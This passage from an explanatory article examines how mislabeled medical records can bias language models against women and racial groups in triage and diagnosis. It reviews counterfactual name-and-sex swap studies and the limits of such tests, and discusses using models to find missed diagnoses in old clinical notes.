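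Filtering notes, adding more of them and swapping the patient's sex have the same limit as other preprocessing. The note about Ruth looks just like a note about a woman who really had indigestion, so a filter can't tell them apart. Adding more notes like Ruth's repeats the wrong diagnosis. Copying her note with the sex changed creates a 58-year-old man with jaw ache and "indigestion", which teaches the model to miss the disease equally in both sexes. *Context is all you need* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can check such a large collection for the reason behind every association, so curation "reduces the problem rather than resolving it".

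Language models have one advantage over a model fitted to a single hospital's records. Their training text can include guidelines that describe women's symptoms correctly, and reports of heart attacks that doctors first missed and later recognized. These documents work like correct labels for patients whom ordinary records mislabel. Researchers can't tell from the training text alone whether these documents influence a model more than the mislabeled records do, so they test the finished models.

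### Changing one word in a case description

The usual test for bias is to give a model the same case twice, with only the patient's race or sex changed. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) did this with 9,346 cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They gave each patient an invented first name, changed both name and sex in the second version, and asked five models for a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the model more often gave the woman the less urgent level.

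| Model | Cases where the level changed | Ratio of changes against women to changes against men | Cases where the level changed with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Removing name, age and sex should make the two versions identical, so any remaining changes come from randomness in the model's answers. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers about as often as before, or more often. The share of changed answers is therefore a poor measure of sex bias in these models.

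The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random changes should favour neither sex. DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00 when the researchers removed name, age and sex. Before that, DeepSeek had a net shift against women in about 4 of every 100 cases, and Gemini in fewer than 2. These shifts are not much larger than those in the Bordeaux study. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where DeepSeek changed its answer against the woman 91 times and against the man 10 times, and Gemini's ratio was 4.83.

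In the best-known pattern in human care, the gap in heart attack deaths between the sexes is widest among younger patients, to women's disadvantage. Gemini's results do not simply repeat this pattern, since its ratio was 0.91 for patients under 45 and 2.13 for those aged 65 or over.

Some developers let several copies of a model discuss a case in the hope that they will correct one another. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested such teams on 120 Boston emergency cases, changing the patient's race. They used five open models: Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.1, MedGemma 27B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Five copies of a model answered separately, then revised their answers over two rounds after seeing answers from some or all of the other copies. A final step combined the answers into one decision. The researchers tried four arrangements of which copies could see which answers.

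All 20 combinations of model and arrangement rated the Black version as more urgent than the white version, by an average of 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level. Instructing the final step to be fair, or hiding the patient's race from it, changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because race had already influenced the answers it combined. Instructing every copy to set stereotypes aside widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Hiding race from every copy necessarily removed the gap, and it barely changed accuracy.

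One would expect the opposite from models that had learned to undertest Black patients. The researchers still consider the difference harmful, because a patient's care should not depend on a racial label. But they could measure accuracy only against triage levels recorded by hospital staff, which were available for 60 of the cases. If nurses had given some Black patients too low a priority, as several studies suggest, the more urgent answer may have been correct.

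### A changed answer is not a missed disease

Gorenshtein and colleagues now argue that a changed answer alone does not show that a model is treating patients unfairly, although three of them had earlier interpreted such changes as bias. Sickle cell disease is more common in Black patients because of inheritance, so race can be a good reason to consider a test. Black patients also receive less pain relief, partly because of clinicians' false beliefs, and a model should not copy that pattern. The researchers propose asking whether an association with race would still exist if nobody had discriminated.

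That question is hard to answer for chest pain. In urgent primary care, *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes* found fewer cases of acute coronary syndrome among women with chest pain than among men. DeepSeek's lower urgency for women could partly reflect this difference in risk, but it could also reflect missed diagnoses if doctors recognized fewer of the women's cases. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) state that they assume the answer should stay the same. They assume this because US triage guidelines have no explicit rules based on demographics, but they acknowledge that sex may justify different decisions.

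A model that gives the same answer when only the patient's sex is changed isn't necessarily fair either. Suppose 30% of women's heart attacks and 10% of men's come with jaw pain and nausea but no chest pain. A model recognizes every heart attack with chest pain and none without it. Changing the patient's sex never changes its answer, but it misses 30% of women's heart attacks and only 10% of men's.

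Finding such a gap requires patients whose true condition is known. In a second experiment, Krieger and colleagues came closer to meeting this requirement by using 50 real notes on patients with cardiovascular disease. They gave GPT-4o a male and a female version of each note, asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, and repeated this 100 times per version. GPT-4o ranked the hospital's discharge diagnosis significantly lower for the female version in eight cases and for the male version in three. In four of these 11 cases, it ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the female version.

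Most of the differences were small, with eight of the 11 under one place. The largest was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, which had an average rank of 9.1 for the woman and 6.2 for the man. The hospital had diagnosed all these patients, so the experiment can't show how GPT-4o would do with patients whose disease doctors missed.

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published quiz cases with known diagnoses. They concluded that the models were biased, partly because 10 of 216 comparisons between racial groups were statistically significant. But they didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 11 significant results. Given a written description of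 the images, GPT-5 was right in 80.5% to 82.3% of cases, whatever the patient's stated race and sex. This is reassuring about the effect of mentioning race and sex, but quiz cases differ from the routine cases that doctors overlook.

When language models are tested on real emergency patients, the labels can still contain doctors' errors. In *EarlyDx* (2026), accuracy was nearly the same across race, sex and language, but declined with age. The reference diagnoses came from the patients' own hospital encounters, so a model's score does not drop when it misses a disease that the doctors also missed.

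The commercial models in these studies are no longer their developers' newest. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* covers some later ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and reports only small sex differences in sensitivity for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released even newer models. The older results remain relevant to open models, because a hospital can keep running its own copy for years.

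### Finding missed diagnoses in old notes

Language models could also help correct labels. A diagnosis code contains only the doctor's conclusion, but the note often also describes the symptoms, and a model can read far more notes than a panel of experts can.

*Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* describes such a search in the records of 15,750 people aged 65 or over with normal cognitive test results. A small model, Med42-v2-8B, searched 605,177 notes for concerns about memory or thinking, and GPT-4o rechecked every note it flagged. Together they found 95.7% of the concerns in the notes used to test them, and 93.5% of their final flags were correct, compared with 64.7% of the small model's flags before the recheck.

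These figures measure how well the models read what somebody wrote, and they are not broken down by group. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* gives some results by sex for models that extract symptoms from notes. Of the symptoms that Llama 3.3 70B reported, 95% were correct for men and 95% for women. However, the share of each group's cases that a model finds matters more for finding missed diagnoses. The comparisons by race are weak, since one of the test sets included only two Black patients and one Asian patient.

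Even if a model reads every group's notes equally well, the labels can still be less accurate for some groups. *Measuring mild cognitive impairment using routinely collected health-care data* explains that clinicians are less likely to document cognitive impairment in underserved groups, partly because of poorer access to care and a lack of suitable tests in the patient's language. If nobody asked about a patient's memory, a model can't find the impairment in the notes.

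Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have a disease, and doctors diagnosed 800 of the men and 700 of the women. The notes describe revealing symptoms for 160 of the 200 missed men, but for only 150 of the 300 missed women. A model that finds 90% of these descriptions in both groups identifies another 144 men and 135 women. The detection rate rises to 94.4% for men and 83.5% for women. The labels improve for both groups, but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to almost 11.

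If developers ask the model for the most likely diagnosis, a model that associates women's heart symptoms with anxiety could put the old error back into the new labels. It is safer to remove the patient's sex from the note and ask whether the note mentions jaw pain, nausea or sweating, because answering doesn't require a judgment about the disease.

In Ruth's case, the answer to all three would be yes, provided the doctor wrote them down. Like an expert's review of the file, these answers could show only that a heart attack was possible. The hospital could then use the flags to decide whom to invite for an ECG, which can still reveal some old heart attacks. It would also need to test a random sample of patients without a flag, because their notes may not mention symptoms that nobody asked about.
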